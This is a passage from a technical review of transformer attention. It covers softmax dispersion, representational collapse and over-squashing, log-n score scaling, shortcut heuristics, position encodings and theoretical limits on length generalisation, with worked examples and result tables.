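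Dispersion matters for what Veličković and colleagues call sharp functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs however many there are. Suppose a model with one head has to name the largest number in a list with one 9 and many 5s. The head outputs a mixture of the vectors for 9 and 5, and the share of 9 shrinks as the list grows. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, at some length the mixture becomes identical to the output for a list of 5s alone, and the model must get one of the two lists wrong. Dispersion does no harm to a head that is meant to average its inputs, like the uniform heads that Wen and colleagues used to match brackets.

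The theorem's assumptions exclude heads that attend only to a fixed number of neighbours, because n stops growing for these heads. The assumptions also exclude a temperature of zero, scores multiplied by a factor that grows with n, inputs of unlimited size, and MLPs with sudden jumps. The theorem does not apply to entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give exact zeros. It also does not apply to attention functions whose weights need not sum to one, although Veličković and colleagues warn that those functions make it harder to rank tokens.

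### Finding the largest of many items

To study dispersion in isolation, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to name the class of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. The table gives its average accuracy over ten training runs, with and without a correction the researchers call adaptive temperature.

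| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 24.9% | 14.0% |

At 16,384 items the network did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Its attention weights had flattened, as the theorem predicts. This dispersion is probably not the only cause of the failure, because larger sets also make the task harder. The two highest priorities differ by about 0.06 on average among 16 items, but by only about 0.00006 among 16,384. Even perfectly sharp attention would fail if the head's scores could not separate such close values.

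A model could delay dispersion by widening the spread, but that requires large weights in the query and key matrices. Veličković and colleagues proved that

δ ≤ 2 · σ_Q · σ_K · ‖y‖ · max ‖xᵢ‖,

where σ_Q and σ_K are the most that the two matrices can stretch any vector, and ‖y‖ and ‖xᵢ‖ are the lengths of the vectors that enter them. Most transformers normalise these vectors to a roughly fixed length first, which leaves the matrices as the main way to widen the spread. Large parameters encourage overfitting, so the wrong item is more likely to get the highest score on an unfamiliar input.

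Setting the temperature to zero after training lowers accuracy because the item with the highest score then gets all the weight. Suppose a wrong item scores 5.0 and the right one 4.9. Ordinary softmax gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48, so later layers may still recover the answer. At zero temperature, the right item gets no weight. Training with a temperature of zero from the start avoids this mismatch between training and use, but it tends to work poorly in large transformers.

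Adaptive temperature is a compromise that leaves the network itself unchanged. The head first computes its usual attention weights and their entropy, which is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all weights are equal. A fitted formula converts the entropy into a temperature of at most 1, which the head uses to recompute the weights. To fit the formula, Veličković and colleagues collected inputs on which the right item did not have the highest score, and found the temperature that gave that item the most weight.

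The gain was small, at most 3.9 percentage points. The fitted formula keeps the temperature above about 0.41, so it widens the spread by a factor of at most about 2.4, and the theorem still applies. Results were better on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which a language model carries out thirty standard algorithms written as text. Adding the correction to a trained Gemma 2B without fine-tuning did not work well, partly because a single number can take up several tokens and a head may need to attend to all of them. Fine-tuning the model with the correction improved results on nearly all the algorithms, though not on a few with long inputs, such as heapsort.

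### Representational collapse and over-squashing

A language model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the final layer, so a difference between two inputs can affect the prediction only if it shows up in that vector. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, identified two ways the difference can disappear.

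The first is representational collapse, in which two different inputs produce almost the same final vector. Take a row of n digits, all ones except for a zero at the end, and compare it with the same row ending in two zeros. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the last token attend equally to every digit, and let the values be 1 for a one and 0 for a zero. The head's output is

(n − 1)/n for one zero, and (n − 1)/(n + 1) for two.

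With n = 10, the outputs are 0.900 and 0.818, which are easy to tell apart. With n = 2,000, they are 0.9995 and 0.9990. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both outputs round to 1. The last token is a zero in both rows, so the residual stream adds the same vector to each. The next layer therefore receives the same vector for both rows, and no later layer can recover the difference.

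The theorem covers unequal weights and any number of layers, but only for pairs of inputs in which one repeats the other's last token. It also assumes that information about position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues show why this assumption is needed with an example in which the scores in one row alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and those in another alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The two sets of weights remain clearly different at any length. A position encoding that preserves such differences could prevent the collapse.

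In Gemma 7B, the final vectors for two rows of ones, one a digit longer than the other, became almost identical when the rows reached about 50 digits. With random digits, this happened at a greater length, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. Gemini 1.5, then Google's leading model, showed a related failure in 2024. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit.

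Over-squashing may explain that difference. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, where it describes information from many points being squeezed through a few connections. Under a causal mask, an early token can reach the last one by many paths, while the last token can only pass information to itself. Barbero and colleagues proved that the final vector's sensitivity to token i is at most

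C × the sum, over all paths from i to the last token, of the product of the weights along the path,

where C is a constant and each token's weight on itself includes the residual connection. The next table works this out for three tokens. Each token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones, and each layer takes half of its output from attention and half from the residual stream.

| Token | Paths through 2 layers | Share after 2 layers | Paths through 10 layers | Share after 10 layers |
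|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.32 | 55 | 0.90 |
| Second | 2 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Last | 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.02 |

After two layers the last token still contributes most to its own vector, but after ten layers nine tenths of that vector comes from the first token. Trained models need not behave this way, since their weights are not equal and often favour recent tokens. The theorem also treats the weights as independent of the input and replaces normalisation with a constant. Because it gives only an upper limit on a token's influence, it can show that the influence is small but not that it is large. Sparse attention would remove many of the competing paths, but it could also cut the only path from an important token.

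### Multiplying the scores by log n

The dispersion theorem requires bounded scores, so the simplest way around it is to make the scores grow with the input length n. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies every score by s log n, where log is the natural logarithm and each head learns its own s. The weight of a token with score z then becomes proportional to n raised to the power sz, which can grow as fast as the total weight of the competitors, since that total grows roughly in proportion to n.

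In Nakanishi's illustration, one token has a score of 3 and all the others have −2, with s set to 0.43. The weight of the high-scoring token is then as follows.

| Tokens | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.943 | 0.940 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 0.9996 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 1.0000 |

If the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 1/s, its weight approaches 1 as n grows. If all the scores differ by less than 1/s, even the largest weight approaches 0, so a head can still average over a long input. With s = 0.43, the threshold is about 2.3.

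Nakanishi arrived at log n by training a language model with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and letting it learn a separate multiplier for each length. The multipliers closely followed a curve of the form a log n + b. He then trained models with and without Scalable-Softmax and tested whether they could recall a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The standard model failed beyond short texts, while the one with Scalable-Softmax remained fairly accurate up to about ten times its training length. At 8,000 tokens, no head in the standard model gave the number much attention, which suggests that dispersion was at least part of the problem. But part of the gap may have another cause, because Nakanishi had also changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, and this hurt the standard model more, even on short texts. Switching a model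 to Scalable-Softmax after training helped much less than training with it from the start.

Scalable-Softmax never sets a weight to zero, so it can help a model handle longer inputs while leaving its attention matrices as dense as before. Better length generalisation therefore does not by itself show that a model needs sparse attention.

### How fast the scores must grow

Too large a multiplier also causes problems. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes a failure at each extreme. When the multiplier is too small, attention is so even that all tokens end up with the same vector (rank collapse). When it is too large, each token attends to a few fixed tokens whatever the input (entropy collapse). A 60-layer model that started training in either state failed to learn.

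*A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) gives a general rule for the multiplier between these extremes. Let N(t) be the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the highest, including the top token. With a multiplier β, each of these tokens has at least exp(−βt) times the top token's weight, so together they outweigh it unless β exceeds about log N(t)/t. The critical multiplier is the largest value of log N(t)/t over all gaps t. If β grows more slowly than this, the difference between the top two weights vanishes, and if it grows faster, one token receives all the weight.

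In Nakanishi's illustration, every competing score is 5 below the top score, so the critical multiplier is (log n)/5, which is 0.46 for 10 tokens and 1.38 for 1,000. Ordinary softmax has a multiplier of 1, which is large enough for 10 tokens but too small for 1,000, as the table shows.

The rule shows that earlier results seemed to conflict because they made different assumptions about the gaps between scores. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the multiplier must grow like log n when each token matches itself best and all other tokens by a similar, smaller amount. If that smaller similarity is ρ, on a scale where a perfect match is 1, the critical multiplier is (log n)/(1 − ρ). Without a residual connection, a smaller multiple of log n merges all the tokens in one layer, and a larger one leaves every token unchanged. The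 proof allows only a fixed number of exact repeats, so it doesn't cover texts where common words recur more times as the text gets longer.

Giorlandino and Goldt derived √(log n) by treating the scores as random draws from a normal distribution. The highest of n such draws moves further from the average as n grows, so the gaps widen on their own and the multiplier can grow more slowly. The model describes a network before training and leaves out any learned relation between a token's meaning and its score. It also drops the dispersion theorem's assumption that scores are bounded.

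The gaps between scores can also shrink as the input grows. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fixes a query and draws n keys at random from a sphere in d dimensions. As n grows, the nearest keys lie closer to the query and become harder to separate. If the scores are multiplied by β, about n · β^(−(d−1)/2) keys are close enough to the query to receive substantial weight. Setting this number to 1 gives a critical multiplier proportional to n^(2/(d−1)). Below this scale, the head averages over more and more keys as n grows. At the critical scale, a few of the nearest keys retain a substantial share of the weight, and above it the nearest key receives all of it.

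Going from a thousand tokens to a million increases the required multiplier about 32-fold when the keys have dimension d = 5, but only 1.25-fold when d = 64, as in the original transformer. If the keys occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space, that lower dimension determines the multiplier. Bruno and colleagues assume independent keys, although they argue that weak dependence would not change the result. Their model also excludes exact repeats, which are common in text.

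Measurements on trained models also contradict the idea that log n is always right. Hayase and Karakida tested multipliers proportional to (log n) raised to various powers in Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. The model predicted text best with a power of about 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and about 2 at 32,768. Their rule for estimating the power from the attention scores alone gave about 2.3 and 1.75. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with learned multipliers on a model with 124 million parameters, the best power was about 0.4 to 0.5. This need not contradict his result, because he fitted a logarithm plus a constant while they left out the constant, and the two curves can look much alike over a limited range of lengths.

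Their rule takes the scores as given, so it cannot predict the right multiplier from a model's design or training data. It also excludes the 3–9% of measured rows in which two tokens tie for the highest score. No multiplier can separate tied tokens, and neither can a sparse attention function that depends only on the scores.

One practical response is to let the model learn the multiplier, as Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) did in *TabICLv2* for a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. A small network computes a scale from log n, and another adjusts it for each query. In a test with one relevant example among a growing number of distractors, accuracy fell under ordinary softmax and, at the largest sizes, under Scalable-Softmax too. The learned version classified all 20 test points correctly even with 15,000 distractors.

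## Shortcuts and other failures on unfamiliar inputs

Sharper attention would fix few of the failures that transformers show on unfamiliar inputs, because a head can attend sharply to the wrong token, and a model can compute the wrong result even when it attends to the right ones. One common cause is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Other failures come from how a model represents positions or from limits on what a transformer can compute.

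### A heuristic in place of an algorithm

Two points in a graph are connected if a path of edges joins them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, trained two-layer transformers to decide this for every pair of points in random 20-point graphs. The models got almost every new random graph of the same kind entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made up of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate groups of ten with an edge between every pair in a group. Extra layers and a wide search over training settings did not help.

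Ye and colleagues traced the failure to a heuristic based on degree, the number of edges at a point. In a random graph, points with many edges usually belong to one large connected group, so two such points are probably connected. In the two separate groups of ten, every point has nine edges, so the heuristic wrongly treats points in different groups as connected.

The models had enough layers for the correct method. Ye and colleagues showed this with a simplified transformer in which each point starts with a list of its direct neighbours. Two points get a positive attention score if their lists overlap, which means they are at most two steps apart. Each point then collects the lists of the points it attends to. Those lists reach one step further, so after one layer it has found everything within three steps. Each further layer triples this distance, so a model with L layers can find connections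 of up to 3^L steps. Ye and colleagues proved that, with non-negative weights, the simplified model cannot be right on every graph that needs longer paths. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit in their tests. The ends of a ten-point chain are nine steps apart, so two layers are just enough to connect them.

The models learned the heuristic from graphs beyond this limit. If two connected points are twelve steps apart, a two-layer model cannot find the path, but training still penalises it for answering "not connected". The model can reduce the penalty by raising the score of every pair of points with many edges. Disconnected graphs discourage this change, because it makes the model answer "connected" for points with no path between them. The mix of training graphs determines which effect is stronger.

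When Ye and colleagues removed every training graph with a connected pair more than nine steps apart, a standard two-layer transformer passed the two-chain test. Removing too many graphs hurt performance. One-layer models can reach three steps, but those trained only on pairs up to two steps apart failed on longer chains. Attention with exact zeros did not prevent the problem, since the simplified transformer can produce them and still learned the heuristic. Matching the training data to the model's capacity did, but this requires a measure of each example's difficulty, which ordinary text lacks.

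### Losing the pattern on longer problems

A model can also do well on familiar inputs and then misapply what it learned to longer ones. *Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of six tasks in which a known procedure determines which earlier tokens the model needs for each output token. To reverse a string, for example, it needs the last character first, then the one before it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and tested it on problems of familiar and longer lengths. They also combined the attention matrices of all layers into one table and measured the share of attention on the needed tokens.

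| Task | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, longer | Attention share, familiar | Attention share, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 95.8% | 53.8% | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| Adding several numbers | 96.9% | 1.6% | 0.138 | 0.078 |
| Long multiplication | 86% | 0% | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Translating symbols with a given table | 100% | 0% | 0.167 | 0.038 |
| Counting upwards | 100% | 65.7% | 0.443 | 0.377 |
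| Reading and writing memory cells | 100% | 99.2% | 0.185 | 0.146 |

Part of the fall in attention is probably dispersion, since longer inputs contain more tokens. But the model's attention also skipped some characters in longer strings, and the model got those characters wrong. On short strings, its attention moved backwards through the characters as it should.

In the memory task, the model put about twice as much attention on the needed tokens when it answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. This suggests that more attention to the right tokens would not fix these errors, though the evidence is weak because fewer than 1% of the answers were wrong. The attention measure also leaves out the MLPs, and even at familiar lengths less than half of the attention fell on the needed tokens. It is therefore better evidence that the attention pattern changes with length than that the model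 ever learned the correct algorithm.

### Position encodings

Scores that depend only on the content of tokens carry no information about their order, so most transformers add a position encoding. An absolute encoding learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. A rotary encoding (RoPE) instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If R(n) is the rotation for position n, then

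(R(n) q) · (R(t) k) = q · (R(t − n) k),

so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, compared rotary and absolute position encodings on a task that requires a head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. They trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, the rotary model still copied the preceding token correctly 83% of the time, and its attention still peaked at the right distance. The absolute model fell to about 7% at every length beyond the training range, close to the 5% expected from guessing. Training on at most 16 tokens never uses the vector for position 17, so that vector contains nothing about the task. Solutions that work at every length exist, but whether training found one here depended on the encoding.

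Rotary encodings also fail at unfamiliar distances. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens. With a rotary encoding, accuracy on the simplest retrieval task fell from 100% to zero when the text doubled in length. In a longer text, the relevant passage can be further from the question than any distance in training, so the slowest rotations reach angles the model has not seen. Slowing the rotations and sharpening attention, without retraining, raised the accuracy of a model with full attention to 99% at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000.

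Leaving out the position encoding did not solve the problem, because a model can still learn positions from the causal mask. As Hu and colleagues trained such a model for longer, its average accuracy rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000 tokens. Absolute positions also became easier to read from its activations. Hu and colleagues suspect the model had overfitted to positions within the training length.

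Hu and colleagues then gave four architectures the same encoding, which keeps only the fast rotations. Three of the four are sparse models that divide the text into blocks and select some of the blocks for each query. They measured how much the entropy, or spread, of attention changed between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Change in entropy | Finding one item | Finding one of several | Tracking variables |
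|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.66 | 75% | 4% | 5% |
| DashAttention | 1.03 | 13% | 1% | 7% |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.22 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100% | 89% | 67% |

Native Sparse Attention's attention was almost as concentrated as that of HiLS, yet it failed most of the retrieval tests. As texts got longer, it ranked the block containing the answer first much less often, while the ranking in HiLS hardly changed. Limiting the number of tokens the model could attend to prevented dispersion but did not ensure that the relevant ones were among them.

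### Predicting which tasks generalise

Transformers can handle inputs longer than those they were trained on for some tasks, but fail on others that look no harder. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proposes that success depends on whether a program in a restricted language, C-RASP, can solve the task at every length. Such a program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and look a fixed distance back. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, it counts both and compares the totals. Attention suits this kind of counting because a head that attends evenly measures the share of tokens with a given property.

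Huang and colleagues proved that an idealised learner generalises on every task with such a program. The learner is given the right answers for all inputs up to half of a maximum length, and picks roughly the simplest transformer that fits them, where simplicity includes having few layers and heads, small weights and low precision. Once the maximum length is large enough, this transformer is also right on inputs up to the full maximum length. The transformers in the proof multiply attention scores by log n, which counteracts dispersion, so dispersion cannot be the cause of the failures that the theory predicts.

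Copying a string is harder for a transformer when tokens repeat. Without repeats, an induction head is enough, because it finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed. When tokens repeat, the current token may appear in several earlier places, so the model has to track its exact position in the string. Huang and colleagues proved that in their idealised transformers, the first N tokens can pass on only an amount of information proportional to log N to the processing of later tokens, but copying an arbitrary string of N tokens needs an amount proportional to N.

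Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training models on lengths up to 50 and testing them on lengths from 101 to 150. The models copied strings well when no symbol was repeated, but struggled when symbols were. Of 17 simple formal languages, the models generalised on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. The failures included parity, which means deciding whether the number of 1s is even, and recognising strings whose last symbol other than "e" is "b". The researchers chose training settings that worked well on lengths up to 100, which gave the models some help.

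Transformers can generalise to longer inputs on one language and fail on a very similar one. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient test for whether they generalise on any given regular language, meaning one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Two of its examples are the language of all strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and the language of all strings built from "ab" and "aabb", and transformers generalise on only one of them.

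The theory guarantees success after training on long enough examples, but it does not specify how long they must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for C-RASP in general, even for programs with two layers. A computable bound exists for transformers with fixed numerical precision, but it is exponential.

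Using longer examples can also help far more than adding short ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, treat the learned function and the correct one as a joint machine that changes state at most C times and never returns to an earlier state. A string is sure to reveal any difference between the functions only if it is long enough to trigger all the changes. With two equally likely symbols, each new symbol triggers the next change with a probability of at least one half. If C is 10, the probability that a random string triggers all ten changes is at least 1 in 1,024 for 10 symbols and at least 0.59 for 20 symbols. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples needed for the guarantee by a factor of about 600. The result assumes fixed precision and no position encoding, and C can be enormous for a realistic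 model.

In the idealised model of *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025), a transformer generalises to longer inputs if each predicted token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens. This condition applies to the task, not the attention matrix. It is not necessary, since transformers also generalise to longer inputs when comparing the numbers of a's and b's, where the answer depends on every token. Letting each token attend to only a few tokens would suit retrieval but hinder counting.

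### What a transformer cannot express and what training does not find

Some tasks may be impossible for a transformer whatever its training. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known limits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can take only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the input. At realistic precision, the problems it can solve in one pass all fall within a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size, built from ordinary logic gates and gates that take a majority vote. Evaluating nested logical formulas and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements probably lie outside this class, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and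 colleagues, 2026).

Very sparse attention can further limit what a transformer can compute. Yuan and colleagues report that transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity or decide which of two symbols is more common, while those with dense softmax attention can do somewhat more.

Limited precision also makes exact reasoning over many steps difficult. If each step can double a small error, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024. Rules with sudden jumps make this worse, because a slight error near a jump changes the answer completely. For example, adding 1 to 998 changes only the last digit, but adding 1 to 999 changes every digit.

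Yuan and colleagues overstate the depth limit, however, when they say that a fixed-depth transformer cannot add multi-digit numbers. A carry reaches a digit exactly when some lower pair of digits adds up to 10 or more and every pair in between adds up to 9. A circuit can check all the possible starting points at once, so addition needs only fixed depth and lies within TC⁰. All the tasks that Huang and colleagues tested are also in TC⁰, including those on which models failed to generalise. Nobody knows whether transformers can compute everything in TC⁰, but the depth limit cannot explain these failures. Huang and colleagues' theory suggests instead that models fail because it is hard to learn one solution that works at every length.

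Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, relaxes the depth limit because the model can continue from its own output. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. Kraus and colleagues proved that this advantage shrinks if the model must also generalise to inputs longer than those it was trained on. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, any chain of thought that can be expressed in C-RASP solves only problems in TC⁰.

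The two obstacles are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues avoid the copying problem by giving each position its own marker token. Instead of searching for the latest value, the model writes down every change, such as "0 to 1", and counts the changes to work out the current value. If the supply of markers grows with the problem, an idealised learner can learn any computation in a form that generalises.

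### Rules and combinations absent from the training data

*Faith and fate* (Dziri, 2023) reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers only 4%. Models succeeded mostly on problems for which the training data contained large parts of the required computation. Dziri and her collaborators concluded that transformers match pieces of computations from their training data instead of carrying out the whole procedure.

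In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a transformer can do more than match similar examples. The model had to predict the next values in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of 1s appear among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. These three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the correct output for one of them. If the withheld pattern is 111, the answer is 1, but the three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. Gray proved that several standard similarity-based methods must therefore get it wrong. A two-layer transformer recovered the missing output in 47 of 60 runs.

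The training data did contain indirect evidence about that entry. The model predicted several time steps in a row, using each prediction as input for the next, so a wrong value for the withheld pattern caused errors in later cells that were checked during training. Two steps are enough to determine the missing entry. On a related rule with eight withheld patterns, average accuracy was 96.7% with this chain of predictions. Without it, accuracy was 63.1%, about what a model could get by favouring the more common output. The transformer inferred a rule from its consequences, which similarity alone does not allow, but the data already determined the answer.

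Gray found a weaker version of the effect in arithmetic. A model had to identify and apply a pair of operations it had never seen together. Across 49 such pairs, it was right 42% of the time on average, compared with 4% for the best similarity-based method.

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) shows how a small transformer can combine familiar parts in new ways. Each prompt defines a few invented words. In one example, A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and "B S D" means "pink blue pink". The model has to interpret "A S B". S gives the colour of the third word, then the first, then the third again, so the answer is "blue red blue". After training on 10,000 prompts, the model answered 94% of 2,000 new ones correctly.

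Tang and colleagues traced this to a short chain of attention heads. Some heads convert the colours in the example into positions (third, first, third). Others link those positions to the new words, and the last heads copy out the matching colours. Editing the activations involved changed the output as Tang and colleagues had predicted. They left out the MLPs and looked for the smallest set of heads that was sufficient, so they did not reverse-engineer the whole model. The test was also fairly mild, since its prompts followed the same general rules as the training prompts and only the combinations were new.

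*Unravelling the Logic* (Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers on logic problems that involve numbers. Performance dropped when the problems became larger or contained irrelevant material, but often remained well above chance.

### How far the criticism reaches in 2026

A transformer trained on short or simple examples of a task may fail on longer or differently structured ones, even when it is capable of a correct solution. The broader claim that transformers cannot reason beyond their training data is no longer tenable. In February 2026, Yuan and colleagues cited the best scores then available on two hard mathematics benchmarks, 23% and 29%, as a sign of how hard discrete reasoning is for these models. Leading AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems.

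Broad training on large amounts of data explains part of the difference. The Llama model that Spiegel and colleagues fine-tuned reversed 96% of familiar-length strings and 54% of longer ones, while the same architecture trained from scratch reversed 5% of familiar-length strings and none of the longer ones. But pretraining hardly helped with longer additions, where accuracy was only 1.6%. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which extends what they can compute in one pass. In the graph task, two layers reach nine steps and ten layers could reach 59,049. However, extra layers alone did not stop Ye and colleagues' models from learning the heuristic.

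Written reasoning helps too, if it takes a suitable form. In the 2023 experiments, writing out the steps raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 59% to 92%, but accuracy on the hardest problems stayed near zero. Dziri took this as a sign that written steps could not fix the problem. Kraus and colleagues later found that the format matters a great deal, using small transformers trained on problems of up to 30 symbols and tested on up to 60. On parity, a standard format failed, but recording each change of value worked at twice the training length. On rearrangements of five objects, position markers extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length. These results come from the best three training runs in each setting.

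Tools can remove the difficult step. A model that uses a calculator must write down the sum correctly but does not have to carry the digits, and a program that checks proofs can reject a faulty argument. A system can also make many attempts at an open problem, where one correct proof is enough. In a test of length generalisation, every wrong answer counts against it. The same system could therefore solve a famous problem and still be unreliable on long, routine ones.

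None of these studies tests a leading 2026 system under a controlled shift. The closest is an experiment by Kraus and colleagues, who tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on logical formulas and series of rearrangements, varying the length from 10 to 30. Without position markers, accuracy fell as the problems grew, sometimes below chance because the models stopped following the instructions. Showing the models how to number the positions generally improved accuracy, especially on longer problems. The models' training data is not public, so it is unclear whether the longer problems were unfamiliar to them or just harder.

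## Why ordinary training leaves attention dense

Standard training optimises a transformer only for accurate predictions, so it puts little pressure on the model to cut connections between tokens, and softmax cannot cut them completely. Penalising the attention weights does not easily fix this, because the most common penalty has no effect on them and others weaken as a weight gets small. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens, but in theory it would take infinitely long to exclude the rest completely.

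### No zeros and no charge for connections

Softmax gives even the lowest-scoring token some weight, and the ratio of two tokens' weights is the exponential of the gap between their scores. The widest gap between highest and lowest scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which still gives the lowest-scoring token about four ten-millionths of the weight of the highest.

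*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) explains this by treating softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem. With scores z and temperature θ, the softmax weights p are the ones that maximise

p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ + θ · H(p), where H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

The first term favours the highest-scoring token, and the entropy H favours spreading the weight out. The slope of H with respect to pⱼ is −log pⱼ − 1, which grows without limit as pⱼ approaches zero, so giving even the worst token a tiny amount of weight always increases the total. Replacing the entropy with a different term can produce weights of exactly zero.

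The prediction loss does not discourage these extra connections, because it depends on the attention weights only through the outputs of the heads. In the "cat sat" example, two very different rows of weights both gave the output (1.320, 0.593). They would have the same loss, so minimising it would not favour either.

Draye and colleagues continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a penalty on each connection, while holding the prediction loss close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. Ordinary training had left nearly all the other connections in place, although the models could learn to predict almost as well without them. The inputs were fairly short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

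### The pressure on a small weight

Training changes an attention weight by changing the scores. Let L be the loss and gⱼ = ∂L/∂pⱼ the rate at which it rises with extra weight on token j. Raising the score zⱼ increases pⱼ and lowers every other weight in the row:

∂pⱼ/∂zⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and ∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for every other token i.

Adding up the effects on the loss gives

∂L/∂zⱼ = gⱼpⱼ − pⱼ(p₁g₁ + … + pₙgₙ) = pⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ),

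where ḡ is the average of the g's, weighted by attention. Gradient descent lowers the score of a token that is worse than this average and raises the score of one that is better. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) calls the difference, with its sign reversed, the token's advantage.

The factor pⱼ makes the gradient on a score proportional to the token's current weight. For example, suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit added to the first number in the output for "down". Then gⱼ is minus the first number in token j's value vector.

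| Token | Weight p | g | g − ḡ | Gradient p(g − ḡ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.087 | 0 | 1.320 | 0.115 |
| cat | 0.644 | −2 | −0.680 | −0.438 |
| sat | 0.237 | 0 | 1.320 | 0.313 |
| down | 0.032 | −1 | 0.320 | 0.010 |

"The" and "sat" are equally unhelpful, but the pressure to reduce the weight on "sat" is 2.7 times as strong because that weight is 2.7 times as large. If "the" had a weight of 0.000001, the pressure to reduce it further would also be only about 0.000001.

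A rough calculation shows how much this slows training. Suppose that a token with a small weight stays worse than average by a constant amount c, while the rest of the row barely changes. Its score then falls at the rate c·pⱼ, so its weight falls at the rate c·pⱼ². After time t the weight is

pⱼ(t) = 1 / (1/pⱼ(0) + ct).

The attention weight takes 900/c units of time to fall from 0.01 to 0.001 and 9,000/c to fall from 0.001 to 0.0001, and it never reaches zero. Real training won't match these times exactly, because all tokens share the same query and key matrices and most optimisers rescale the gradients.

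The pressure also disappears when tokens are interchangeable. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows that the gradient for an attention score can be close to zero even when the gradient for the attention weight is large. If two tokens supply the same useful information, the gain from attending more to one cancels the loss from attending less to the other. Training therefore does little to make a model attend to a single copy of a digit once it has spread copies over many positions, as Draye and colleagues' dense addition model did.

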